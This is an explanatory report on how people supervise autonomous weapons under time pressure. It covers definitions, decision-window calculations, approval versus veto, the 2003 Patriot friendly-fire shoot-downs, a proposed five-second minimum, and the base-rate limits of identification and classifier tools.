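# Human control of autonomous weapons under time pressure, and the decision to destroy one that goes wrong

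## What an autonomous weapon is and who supervises it

An autonomous weapon is one that can select and attack targets without further human action once a person has activated it. For decades, navies have had autonomous guns that shoot down incoming missiles faster than a crew could aim. Armies now also use drones that search for a target and dive into it. An operator usually supervises the weapon and can approve its attacks, stop it or redirect it, but often has only seconds to do so. The operator's commander decides whether to use the weapon, and both rely on the people who designed and tested it.

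No treaty defines "autonomous weapon". States have argued over the definition for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In November 2026 they gave their experts another two years, according to the news outlet Anews. Most discussions use either an American definition or a Red Cross one.

### Definition by function

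The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which revised a 2012 policy, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days. That deadline passed in early September and no new text appears to be public, so this report uses the 2023 definition.

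The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva body that promotes the laws of war, defines an autonomous weapon in nearly the same words but adds how it works. According to its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), sensors on the activated weapon measure things like heat, shape, speed or radar reflections. The weapon attacks when those readings fit a "target profile", a generalised description of a type of target, such as the infrared signature and speed of a kind of military vehicle. It does not need artificial intelligence to do this. Because the sensor readings trigger the attack, the user cannot know in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, or when, or where.

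The definitions differ on borderline cases such as landmines. A landmine goes off when something touches or approaches it, and no person picks the victim, so the ICRC counts mines as crude autonomous weapons. The American Directive does not cover mines.

Weapons that choose a target within a group are harder to classify. U.S. Department of Defense policy has a middle category, the semi-autonomous weapon, which is intended to engage only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but every tank of a certain model does not. A drone that flies to the chosen formation and picks one tank by itself is therefore semi-autonomous under American policy, but it seems autonomous under the Red Cross wording because a target profile determines which tank it hits.

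A weapon's category under the American definitions can also become unclear during a mission. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a legal analysis from July 2026, describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation 20 minutes after scouts have seen it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to take cover. The current text does not make clear whether the drones may then search the area for single tanks. The commander approved an attack on a formation, and it is doubtful that this approval covers individual tanks the drones find.

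Some equipment called autonomous fits neither definition. A remotely piloted drone may fly very far from its pilot, but the pilot can still make every decision about targets and force. With a drone that only holds a lock, a person picks a vehicle on the screen, and the software then follows it and steers towards it, even if radio contact breaks. Just Security describes earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone, as working this way.

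The U.S. Department of Defense also classifies "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous, provided that crews follow procedures that make it as likely as possible that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. This condition concerns how the crew uses the missile more than the missile itself. For example, if a crew fires the same missile into a busy strait, the seeker may detect a ferry.

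The most disputed exclusion is software that only recommends targets. The ICRC keeps it outside its definition, but *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. That argument has some force when the volume of targets is high. Ukraine's Avengers platform identifies up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in drone and camera footage, and people then validate the targets and assign the munitions, according to *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief. At that rate the platform identifies one about every 50 seconds, and how much the human check adds depends on how many people share the work. But a person still has to act before anyone gets hurt, which matters for the question of who can stop an attack.

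| Equipment | U.S. Department of Defense | ICRC |
|---|---|---|
| Drone whose pilot picks each target and fires | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Drone or missile holding a lock on a target that a person chose | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Software that recommends targets | Outside the policy unless part of a weapon | Outside the definition |
| Drone that picks one tank from a chosen formation | Semi-autonomous | Probably autonomous |
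| Ship's close-defence gun in automatic mode | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Autonomous |
| Drone that searches an area for a type of target | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Landmine | Outside the policy | Autonomous |

### In, on and out of the loop

A second set of terms describes the person's role. The quickest way to tell these roles apart is to ask what happens if the person does nothing.

A weapon with a human in the loop does not fire until a person makes it fire. The pilot of a strike drone, for example, watches the video, picks out a vehicle and fires. If the pilot looks away, the drone keeps circling without firing.

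With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks without waiting for approval, while an operator watches and can cancel. For example, a ship's close-defence gun in automatic mode tracks an object by radar, compares its speed and course with those of an attacking missile, and opens fire if they match. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor, a drone that destroys incoming Russian drones in the air, also needs no approval for each intercept. The Cipher Brief defends that choice, arguing that waiting for approvals during a mass attack could lead to more deaths, including civilian deaths.

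With a human out of the loop, the attack goes ahead and nobody can stop it. For example, a crew sends a drone to search an area for a type of target, and the drone then operates without their control. An early example is the Israeli Harpy, which could detect and attack enemy radars from the early 1990s. A newer one may be the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous, and it reportedly finds, selects and attacks targets without an operator, even where radio control is impossible. Just Security cites both weapons.

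These labels describe how a weapon is used, so the same weapon's label can change quickly. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each target, which is "in the loop". Outsiders can rarely tell from the wreckage which label applied. A 2021 UN report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones hunting retreating forces in Libya without a data link to an operator, and some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous. Just Security notes that the manufacturer disputes this.

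The loop terms match the U.S. Department of Defense's categories only roughly. "In the loop" is close to semi-autonomous, and "on the loop" is close to operator-supervised autonomous. But a fire-and-forget missile counts as semi-autonomous because a person chose its target, even though that person may have no way to stop the attack after launch.

Officials also use the terms loosely. In April 2026 the US military revised its doctrine on choosing targets. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News report, the new text refers to future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move the human from in the loop to on the loop. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". In the strict sense of the term, that cannot apply to an automatic gun on a warship,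 which American policy allows to fire without approval. The reply makes sense only if "in the loop" means that some person is in charge.

### Who stands in the chain

The designer acts first, often years before any attack. Under the Directive, designers must give the operator controls that a trained person readily understands, feedback on the weapon's state, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. They must also build the weapon to finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or ask the operator for more input. Testers then try the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. Senior officials review some types of weapon before development and again before use.

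The commander chooses the weapon, the area, the duration and the kind of target. The operator, whom the U.S. Department of Defense defines as a person who operates a platform or weapon system, watches the weapon as it operates. One person can hold both roles, but they require different knowledge. The commander should know why they chose that area and kind of target, and the operator should know what the weapon is doing at the moment.

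In the first edition of *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that a human always makes the decision to launch an autonomous weapon and carry out the attack. It therefore rejects some advocates' description of these weapons as making decisions. Because commanders cannot know which object will trigger a strike, the ICRC holds that they must judge in advance whether every possible strike would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. This is feasible for a gun that fires at fast objects over open sea for an hour, but it is hard to see how anyone could do it for a drone that searches a town for a day. The less an operator can do during the attack, the more depends on what the commander, the designer and the tester did beforehand.

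American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not specify what level is appropriate. According to Just Security, US diplomats explained in 2016 that this is deliberate, because the right level changes with the setting. So the standard does not require a person to approve each shot.

The White House memorandum tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or substantially alter it without the government's knowledge and approval. The military chain of command, rather than the manufacturer, is therefore responsible for stopping the weapon.

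### Two decisions

An operator may have to decide whether the weapon should strike a target now, and also whether to keep the weapon in operation or switch it off, crash it or blow it up. These two decisions are easy to confuse.

Both appear in American policy, in separate places. An operator-supervised weapon must allow the operator to "intervene and terminate engagements" before the damage becomes unacceptable. The U.S. Department of Defense has also adopted an ethical principle for AI that calls for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The ICRC wants a treaty to require timely intervention and deactivation and, where necessary, self-destruction.

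The two decisions need different evidence. To judge an attack, the operator has to know whether the target is a rocket launcher or a lorry, and who is standing beside it. To judge the weapon, the operator has to know whether it obeys commands, whether its position data are right, and whether it is still doing the task that the commander set, none of which even a sharp picture of the target can show.

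Wrongly stopping an attack also has different consequences from wrongly destroying a weapon. An operator who stops one attack by mistake can often allow the next, unless the target was a missile seconds from the ship. Destroying the weapon means losing it for good, may leave people undefended, and sends wreckage and perhaps a live warhead down somewhere. An operator who refuses an attack therefore doesn't have to destroy the weapon, and most refusals should end with it still working.

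### Four causes of a wrongful attack

When an autonomous weapon attacks something it should not, the cause is often something other than a malfunction, though people tend to call it one. The Directive uses the word "failure" for many causes, including human error, malfunctions, coding errors, lost communications, cyber-attacks, jamming and decoys. That is reasonable for a department that wants fewer unintended attacks of every kind, but an operator with seconds to act needs finer distinctions.

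A malfunction is behaviour that departs from the weapon's design. For example, a gun might keep firing after the operator has cancelled the attack, or a coding error might send a drone outside its search area.

An autonomous weapon can misidentify a target while working just as its makers built it, for example when a civilian vehicle happens to fit the target profile. Technicians who inspect the weapon afterwards will find nothing broken.

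A weapon can correctly carry out a bad order, as when a commander draws the search area around an inhabited village, relies on an old report, or orders an attack that the law forbids. This cause is easy to miss because the U.S. Department of Defense defines an "unintended engagement" mainly as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. That definition would not cover a commander who names the wrong building, because the commander did mean to target it.

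Enemy interference includes jamming, which blocks radio signals with noise; spoofing, which sends the weapon false signals; decoys; and hacking. The ICRC says these dangers are rarely as great in peacetime, and concludes that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war. Good results on a test range are therefore weaker evidence of how a weapon will perform in war than they seem.

The causes can combine. An enemy can use a decoy to cause a wrong identification, or spoofing to steer a working drone into the wrong valley. It helps to ask what would have prevented the attack: a repair, a narrower target profile, a different order, or better protection against the enemy. Investigators need the answer to establish who is responsible after deaths like those in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, and the operator needs at least a guess while the weapon is still moving.

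In an invented case, a drone is searching a road for rocket launchers under an operator's supervision. It turns towards a lorry, and the video shows a load of pipes and a family in the cab. The operator first orders the drone to stop, whatever the cause, but the next step depends on what went wrong. If the software mistook the pipes for launch tubes, the drone is otherwise working properly and will obey, so the operator can send it home. The operator should also warn everyone who flies the same software, because their drones are likely to make the same mistake. If a fault makes the drone ignore the order, the operator must immediately disable or destroy it, though the other drones may well be fine. If the commander declared the road free of civilians based on last week's report, destroying the drone achieves little, because the next one will arrive with the same task. The operator has to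 reach the commander and get the order changed. If the enemy is feeding the drone a false position, the operator cannot trust the map on the screen, even where it shows empty ground that looks safe to crash the drone on.

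## How much time the operator has, and where in it a human decides

An operator who has to approve or stop an attack needs to know the decision window, which is the time between receiving usable information and the last moment a decision can still take effect. For a shot at an incoming missile, speeds and distances largely determine the window's length, so a crew can calculate it before anything appears on the radar.

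### The window for a defensive shot

Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile at range R, flying straight at the ship at a constant speed v. The crew must stop it by range K, because any closer and the wreckage could still hit them. The missile takes (R − K)/v seconds to get that close. The ship's interceptor flies at speed u and needs K/u seconds to reach range K, so it has to leave that much earlier. The ship's own equipment also takes time, first to turn radar echoes into something a person can read and then to launch after the decision. Call those delays s. The operator gets what is left, W:

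W = (R − K)/v − K/u − s

In an invented example, the radar detects a missile at 25 km, and the crew must stop it by 2 km. At 300 metres per second, the missile reaches the 2 km line in 76.7 seconds. The interceptor flies at 900 metres per second and needs 2.2 seconds to get there, and the system's delays take another 10. This leaves the operator about 64 seconds.

A faster missile or a later detection shortens this quickly:

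| Invented case | Decision window |
|---|---|
| Missile at 300 m/s, detected at 25 km | 64 s |
| Missile at 300 m/s, detected at 10 km | 14 s |
| Missile at 900 m/s, detected at 25 km | 13 s |
| Missile at 900 m/s, detected at 10 km | None (3 s too late) |

Leaving time for a second shot also shortens the window. If the crew needs 5 seconds to see that one interceptor has missed and to launch another, the first has to meet the slower missile at about 4.2 km instead of 2 km, which cuts the window from 64 seconds to about 55.

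In the last row of the table, even an instant approval comes too late, so the ship needs a weapon that reacts faster or fires by itself. With these figures, the operator has no time to decide if the radar first detects a slow missile at 5.7 km or a fast one at 13 km. A commander who knows those distances can choose the weapon's mode before an attack.

W is an upper limit, because it assumes that the operator is watching the right screen and can read the answer off it. In July 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship in the Strait of Hormuz, had about four minutes between an aircraft's appearance on radar and the decision to fire. They mistook an airliner for an Iranian fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. In *Machine Failing*, a study of how software contributes to military accidents, Ding (2024) notes that the ship's combat system had correct data showing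 the aircraft climbing, while the crew reported it descending. The display did not show how fast altitude was changing, so during combat controllers had to compare readings taken at different moments and calculate the rate in their heads or on a scratch pad. An engineer at the manufacturer had argued unsuccessfully for such an indicator in the 1970s.

Faster software lengthens the window by shrinking s, but the operator may need more than the added time to check its conclusions. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, doubt that faster software gives people more time in nuclear early warning, where a missile typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact. Even very accurate software may occasionally report an attack that is not happening. With nuclear weapons at stake, people have to check each report, which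 is harder when they cannot see how the software reached its conclusion. Similarly, on the ship, software that cuts s from 10 seconds to 4 gives the operator 6 more seconds, but if its conclusions take 15 seconds longer to check, the operator loses 9 seconds overall.

Amoroso and colleagues call a shortage of time "induced" when it has nothing to do with speed and distance. Their example is Israel's use of target-recommending software in Gaza, as reported by +972 Magazine and Local Call. One anonymous source said they spent about 20 seconds on each person marked by the Lavender software, mainly to check that the target was male. Another said that superiors judged the staff by how many targets they produced. According to the same reporting, the software was wrong in about 10% of cases. If these accounts are accurate, the checks were short because of the pace that superiors expected, and an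 order could have made them longer. An order cannot slow an incoming missile, so whenever an operator is short of time, it is worth asking who or what caused the shortage.

### Calling off an attack already under way

Once a weapon is on its way, the operator's time to call it off is the time to impact, minus the communication delay in both directions and the time the weapon needs to steer clear. In a hypothetical case, a drone is 1,200 metres from a lorry and flying towards it at 40 metres per second, so it will hit in 30 seconds. The video reaches the operator 1 second late, the command to break off takes another second to arrive, and the drone needs 4 seconds to pull away. This leaves the operator 24 seconds to act.

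Operators can also abort some interceptors in flight. Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, allows this, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an army psychologist who has worked on the system for more than 35 years.

If the ship in the earlier example had such an interceptor, its crew could wait until the last moment to fire and have 64 seconds to think beforehand, but the interceptor would then fly for only 2 seconds, which is too short to reconsider. If the crew instead fired as soon as it could, the interceptor would meet the missile about 18 seconds after launch, and the crew could abort the interceptor for most of that time. Firing early may waste an interceptor, and it is safer only if the abort command works and somebody keeps examining the evidence after launch, which people who have just fired may not be inclined to do.

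### Approval, veto and limits set beforehand

A weapon with a human in the loop holds fire until the operator approves each attack, whereas one with a human on the loop attacks unless the operator vetoes it. The commander can also decide before launch, by setting limits on area, time and type of target and leaving the weapon to attack whatever fits them.

An invented example shows how much depends on whether attacks go ahead when the operator doesn't respond in time. Software recommends 100 attacks, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. The operator has time to review 60% of them, and approves every right one and rejects 80% of the wrong ones. If unreviewed attacks are held, 54 right attacks and, on average, 1.2 wrong ones go ahead. If unreviewed attacks go ahead by default, the totals rise to all 90 right attacks and an average of 5.2 wrong ones.

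So the veto adds 36 right attacks and 4 wrong ones. These are the 40 recommendations that nobody finished reviewing, so the operator's skill has no effect on them. On these figures, a commander should prefer the veto only if one wrong attack is less bad than nine missed right ones. That may well be true for a ship under missile attack, since a single missed missile can kill much of the crew. It is much less plausible for a drone hunting lorries, because the drone may get another chance at a lorry that escapes.

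The example probably overstates how well the veto works, because it assumes that wrong recommendations are as likely as right ones to get a full review. In practice, confusing cases take longest to review, so wrong recommendations are likely to be more common among the unfinished reviews than among the finished ones.

Limits set beforehand work by removing recommendations before anybody has to look at them. Suppose the commander forbids attacks near a village and after dark, which rules out 7 of the 10 wrong attacks and also 15 of the 90 right ones. With no operator at all, 75 right attacks and 3 wrong ones go ahead. The commander can also combine limits with either form of supervision:

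| Arrangement (invented figures) | Right attacks | Wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each attack | 54 | 1.2 |
| Veto | 90 | 5.2 |
| Limits only | 75 | 3 |
| Limits and approval | 45 | 0.4 |
| Limits and veto | 75 | 1.6 |

Different guesses about the village would change the last three rows considerably. But limits take none of the operator's time during the attack, so there is little reason to use them instead of supervision where supervision is possible.

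The main advantage of requiring a person to approve each shot is that the weapon does nothing if the operator faints or the radio link breaks. In a mass attack, however, doing nothing can be fatal. Hawley, who is sceptical of automation generally, accepts that people approving each shot could not cope with a large salvo of ballistic missiles. He adds that operators can also trust a machine too little and hold it back when it should be left to act on its own.

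An operator who only has to veto can keep up with such a salvo, but must watch a machine that is nearly always right and step in on the rare occasions when it is wrong. Hawley thinks people are very poor at this. Long quiet periods wear down their attention, and because they no longer do the task themselves, they take longer to understand what is happening when something unusual occurs. In his view, a highly automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

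A rested commander can set limits before launch, with time to think, so they do not rely on an operator staying attentive. But they depend on conditions staying as the commander expected, and a limit on area does not protect a family that drives into the area ten minutes after launch.

### One operator, many weapons

All of this gets harder when one person supervises several weapons. Suppose each drone in a group recommends an attack every five minutes on average, and a proper review takes 20 seconds. Fifteen drones would take up all of the operator's time. Eight would take up just over half of it, so if recommendations arrive at random, about half will come while the operator is reviewing another. If two arrive together and each must be decided within 30 seconds, the operator will have 10 seconds left for the second, half the time a proper review takes.

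Suppose the overloaded operator in the earlier example finishes only 20% of reviews. If each attack needs the operator's approval, 18 right attacks and 0.4 wrong ones go ahead, so the commander notices that the weapons are achieving little. If attacks go ahead unless the operator vetoes them, 90 right attacks and 8.4 wrong ones go ahead, and the operation looks successful from headquarters.

An operator can also keep up by checking less. If the operator gets through all 100 recommendations but catches only 20% of the wrong ones, requiring approval formally keeps a human in the loop but results in 90 right attacks and 8 wrong ones, almost the same as giving an overloaded operator a veto.

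The Cipher Brief recommends limiting how many priority alerts one person can receive in a given time, and treating approval rates near 100% under heavy load as a warning sign. But if the software is right 99 times in 100, a careful operator will also approve 99 recommendations in 100. A better test would be to plant known errors among the recommendations in an exercise and count how many the operator catches.

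### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

Patriot's record in the 2003 invasion of Iraq is the best-documented case of problems with mode, time and trust occurring together. The operator must approve each shot in the system's semi-automatic mode but can only veto shots in its automatic mode. According to Hawley, the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s US system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are easier to make. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because the missiles came too fast for people to handle each step. Hawley warned of trouble in a 1992 paper, but the Army did not change its approach.

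In 2003 Patriot's task was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, though its crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, judged that Patriot did its main job well. It engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it protected, and none caused damage or deaths.

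In the early hours of 23 March, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile on their screen, heading straight at them. Their equipment sent an "identification friend or foe" signal, which a friendly aircraft answers automatically, but got no answer. The crew fired and killed both men in the Tornado. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the crew had followed their rules of engagement.

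It also found that many things had to go wrong together. The software's description of an anti-radiation missile was broad enough to fit a descending Tornado, because it covered the many types in use around the world. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery could send the encrypted identification signal, but nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler one that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have shown them a friendly aircraft.

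The crew had about one minute to decide. The inquiry thought the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed if they had delayed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their practice had not focused on spotting false alarms. A real anti-radiation missile might have killed them if they had waited too long, so it is hard to blame them for firing. Still, part of the rush came from their training rather than from the speed of the approaching object. Knowing how long they could safely wait (the quantity W) would have helped them.

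Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 fighter. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and hit it with a missile, but luckily nobody was hurt.

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before any shot. As Hawley explains, they had the batteries keep their launchers on standby while the software stayed in automatic mode, so that nothing could fire until somebody brought a launcher back to ready. In effect, a human now had to approve a shot rather than veto it, as long as everybody remembered how the arrangement worked. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. Because the software was in automatic mode, the order in effect gave permission to fire, and the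 first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, who was on a bombing run near Karbala according to CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet*, was killed.

An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the directing officer because, it said, he had enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight and doubts that the launch crew knew they had engaged an aircraft. Before the interceptor arrived, the officer would have had to recognise that a launch he had not intended was under way, and then that its target did not exist.

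Ding counts three friendly-fire cases in 12 engagements, but one of them is the F-16 incident, in which Patriot did not fire. Hawley counts two in 11, which better measures how often Patriot shot at the wrong target. By that count, almost one engagement in five was against a friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in those 30 days, according to the Defense Science Board, so Patriot shot down about one friendly flight in 20,000. When friends outnumber enemies by more than 4,000 to one, even very rare mistakes about friends make up a large share of all the shots. An operator who knows that ratio has good reason to doubt an alarm, even from software that seldom errs.

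The Defense Science Board named three shortfalls. First, the identification equipment performed very poorly, as it already had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Second, air defence systems did not share information, so a battery could be very isolated. Third, Patriot operated largely automatically and its operators were trained to trust the software, which suited heavy missile attacks much better than a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board wanted changes to software, displays and training that would give operators more control. Ding traces these problems further back, to a development process in which the manufacturer heard from soldiers only when the design was nearly finished.

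Requiring approval for every Patriot shot might have saved Lieutenant White, because the directing officer did not intend to fire. It probably would not have saved the Tornado, because in the British account the crew decided to fire and launched the missile themselves, with about a minute to do so. They needed working identification codes and a link to someone with the full air picture. Such failures have continued since 2003. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that a US Navy ship shot down one of the Navy's own jets in December 2024, after key systems had kept failing for weeks.

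The immediate remedy in 2003 was to move the decision up the chain of command. The Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers specifically authorised it. This made s in the formula much larger, and Hawley notes that there is often too little time to get permission to fire at a ballistic missile. He thinks the rule in effect took Patriot out of the war. No more ballistic missiles came, so the rule was never tested against one.

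### A five-second minimum

In 2026 the American advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI, proposed that Congress require a decision window of at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. Commanders could waive the rule where a mission required it, as long as Congress was notified. Weapons for urgent defence would be exempt. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* lists as examples the Trophy and Iron Fist systems, which protect vehicles from rockets and missiles; guns that shoot down artillery shells and mortar rounds; and "other inbound intercepts".

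The five-second figure comes mainly from research on drivers taking back control from self-driving cars. According to ARI, people with less than about three seconds cannot form even a minimal picture of the situation, their understanding keeps improving up to about seven seconds, and more time adds little after that. ARI's main source is *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?*, a 2017 laboratory study by Lu, Coster and de Winter. Five seconds is a compromise between three and seven, and ARI describes it as a bare minimum rather than an ideal.

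Even if the driving figures are sound, they are a doubtful guide to how much time an operator needs. A driver who looks up sees cars on a road and already knows how cars behave, but an operator looking at a radar symbol has to work out what the object is, and the answer may not be on the screen. How long that takes depends on the display and on whom the operator can call. The driving figures do support the narrower claim that approval given within a second or two is unlikely to involve any judgement.

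ARI also cites combat research in which identification got worse when position updates were delayed by about ten seconds. It treats this as the longest useful wait, but the research concerns how old the operator's information is. An operator can spend thirty seconds studying a picture that is refreshed every second, so the finding sets no limit on time to think.

The proposal's main historical example is the Tornado shoot-down. ARI writes, citing Hawley, that the operator had less than ten seconds between detection and the missile's impact, but Hawley's account of the shoot-down contains no such figure. According to the Ministry of Defence summary, the crew had about one minute for the decision alone, roughly twelve times the proposed five-second minimum, and still fired. The proposal's exemptions also seem to cover both of Patriot's fatal shots, so the five-second rule would probably not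 have applied to either. The crew fired on the Tornado as an incoming anti-radiation missile, and the software treated the false track near Karbala as a ballistic missile. ARI concedes that the Tornado case does not prove that five seconds would have prevented the shoot-down.

A five-second delay matters little when an attack is not urgent, such as when a drone is circling above a parked lorry. Against the incoming missile in the first example, the same delay would use up 8% of a 64-second window but more than a third of a 13-second one, so ARI has good reason to exempt missile defences.

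The law would also have to specify whether the weapon may fire if the operator doesn't respond, which could matter more than the number of seconds. ARI wants human approval to be the normal arrangement, but a rule that required only a five-second delay would also allow the weapon to fire by itself when the delay ended. Nor would the delay guarantee that the operator gives each attack enough attention. If ten recommendations reach one operator at once, the ten delays run simultaneously, leaving an average of half a second for each.

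Eric Wesley, a retired American lieutenant general, and Aaron Poynton, who runs a defence technology company, argue in Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* that the human decision should instead come earlier. They were responding to a bill in Congress, H.R. 9729, and do not mention ARI, but their argument applies to any rule about the final seconds. In their example, a commander authorises a weapon to attack enemy armoured vehicles in a defined area for one hour, and sets how confident the software must be and when it must break off. They ask what an operator adds after 18 hours awake, with seconds to click "approve", and suggest that the click may be a ritual that reassures the public.

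They also compare accuracy. A retired general recalled that the Army could consider a tank gunner ready for battle after he correctly identified 80% of the vehicles on a set of flash cards, while experimental software reached about 98.8% on recognition tasks. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because recognising a vehicle type is only part of judging an attack, which also depends on who is nearby and whether the crew is surrendering. And 98.8% isn't high when almost everything in view is friendly. An error rate of 1.2% across the 41,000 sorties over Iraq would have meant about 490 mistakes. The comparison is also between a person and a machine, when the practical choice is usually between a machine alone and a machine with a person checking it.

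The two sides' positions overlap. ARI accepts automatic defence against incoming weapons, and Wesley and Poynton want the strictest human review for weapons that select people as targets or operate in populated areas. They also want commanders to be able to supervise an operation and end it. The two sides disagree mostly about the case in between, a weapon that searches for military vehicles in a defined area away from civilians. Limits set beforehand seem reasonable in that case if the area is small, the mission is short and the commander's information is up to date.

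Patriot gives some support to deciding earlier. The software's description of an anti-radiation missile was a limit that people had set beforehand, and the British inquiry concluded that it should have been much tighter, based on the known threat from Iraqi missiles. A tighter description might have prevented the Tornado from being shot down without taking any of the crew's time. But whoever wrote the broad description could not know what would be in the air over Kuwait that night, and the Army had taught the crew, who had some of that information, to trust the software.

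## What identification and assessment tools tell the operator

The crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 fired at a symbol on a screen. Most air defence operators also work from symbols, labels and numbers, which are produced by assessment tools. These tools are software or sensors that show the operator what a target is, what harm an attack may do, or what state the weapon is in. Each kind fails differently, and an operator with seconds to act has no time to work out which failure has occurred.

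### Transponders and shared tracks

An identification friend or foe (IFF) system checks only whether an object's transponder replies to a coded radio signal, which takes well under a second. Kevin Eyer, a retired US Navy captain who commanded three cruisers, writes in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that a cruiser's missile system sends this signal before any shot and will not fire at an object that returns the correct encrypted reply, known as Mode 5.

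A correct transponder reply is strong evidence that a contact is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a dead transponder, missing codes and a fault in the ship's own receiver can all look the same on the screen. In an invented example, a radar shows 1,000 contacts, of which 980 are friendly and 20 are hostile and never reply. If 1% of the friendly contacts also fail to reply, about 10 of the 30 silent contacts are friendly. If 10% fail, 98 of the 118 silent contacts are friendly. If the ship's own receiver breaks, all 1,000 contacts are silent, and the operator can't use silence to tell which are hostile.

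A shared track picture combines data from many ships and aircraft. American forces build theirs largely on Link 16, a radio data network over which each aircraft regularly broadcasts its own position and identity. A ship can then label a contact that its own sensors cannot identify. But the network can drop out, and one station's wrong label can spread to everyone else's screen. Positions also go out of date quickly. A friendly jet flying at 250 metres per second covers 2.5 km in ten seconds, so a late update can leave its label on empty sky or on another object.

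This matters most when friend and enemy are close together. During the 2026 war with Iran, a US official told CNN that near misses between friendly forces were common over the Strait of Hormuz. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Probes Alarming New Theory in F-16 Downing* reports that aircraft defending ships there fly so close to drones and missiles that it is "hard to tell what's what".

### What a classifier's score means

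An image classifier finds objects in a picture and labels them, for example as "vehicle" or "person", usually with a confidence score. It can relabel every frame of a video, so its labels are rarely out of date. But it can recognise only the kinds of object in its library, and anything else may get the wrong label or no label.

It is less clear than their makers assume that labels improve decisions. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues asked people to shoot or hold fire in simulated battlefield scenes, with and without a classifier's help. The labels made no significant difference in simple scenes, where people trusted their own eyes. This finding offers limited guidance for someone watching a radar screen, who cannot see the scene directly.

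Even a very good classifier can produce alarms that are wrong half the time. In another invented example, 20 of 1,000 contacts are hostile. The classifier flags 95% of the hostile contacts and only 2% of the harmless ones. It therefore raises 19 true alarms and about 20 false ones, because 2% of 980 is 19.6. The same classifier does much better or worse as the share of hostile contacts changes:

| Hostile contacts in 1,000 (invented) | True alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is right |
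|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 190 | 16 | 92% |
| 20 | 19 | 20 | 49% |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 9% |

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the software is right. For example, of all the contacts given a 90% score for being hostile, about 90% should be hostile. A classifier can sort contacts accurately and still give scores that are far too high.

The percentage on the operator's screen also depends on where the testers tried the classifier. If they tried the same classifier on a range where half the contacts were hostile, it would flag 475 hostile contacts and 10 harmless ones out of 1,000, so an alarm would be right 98% of the time. The makers could honestly program the screen to show "98%" with each alarm. Over a sea where only 2% of contacts are hostile, the screen would still show 98%, but only 49% of alarms would be right.

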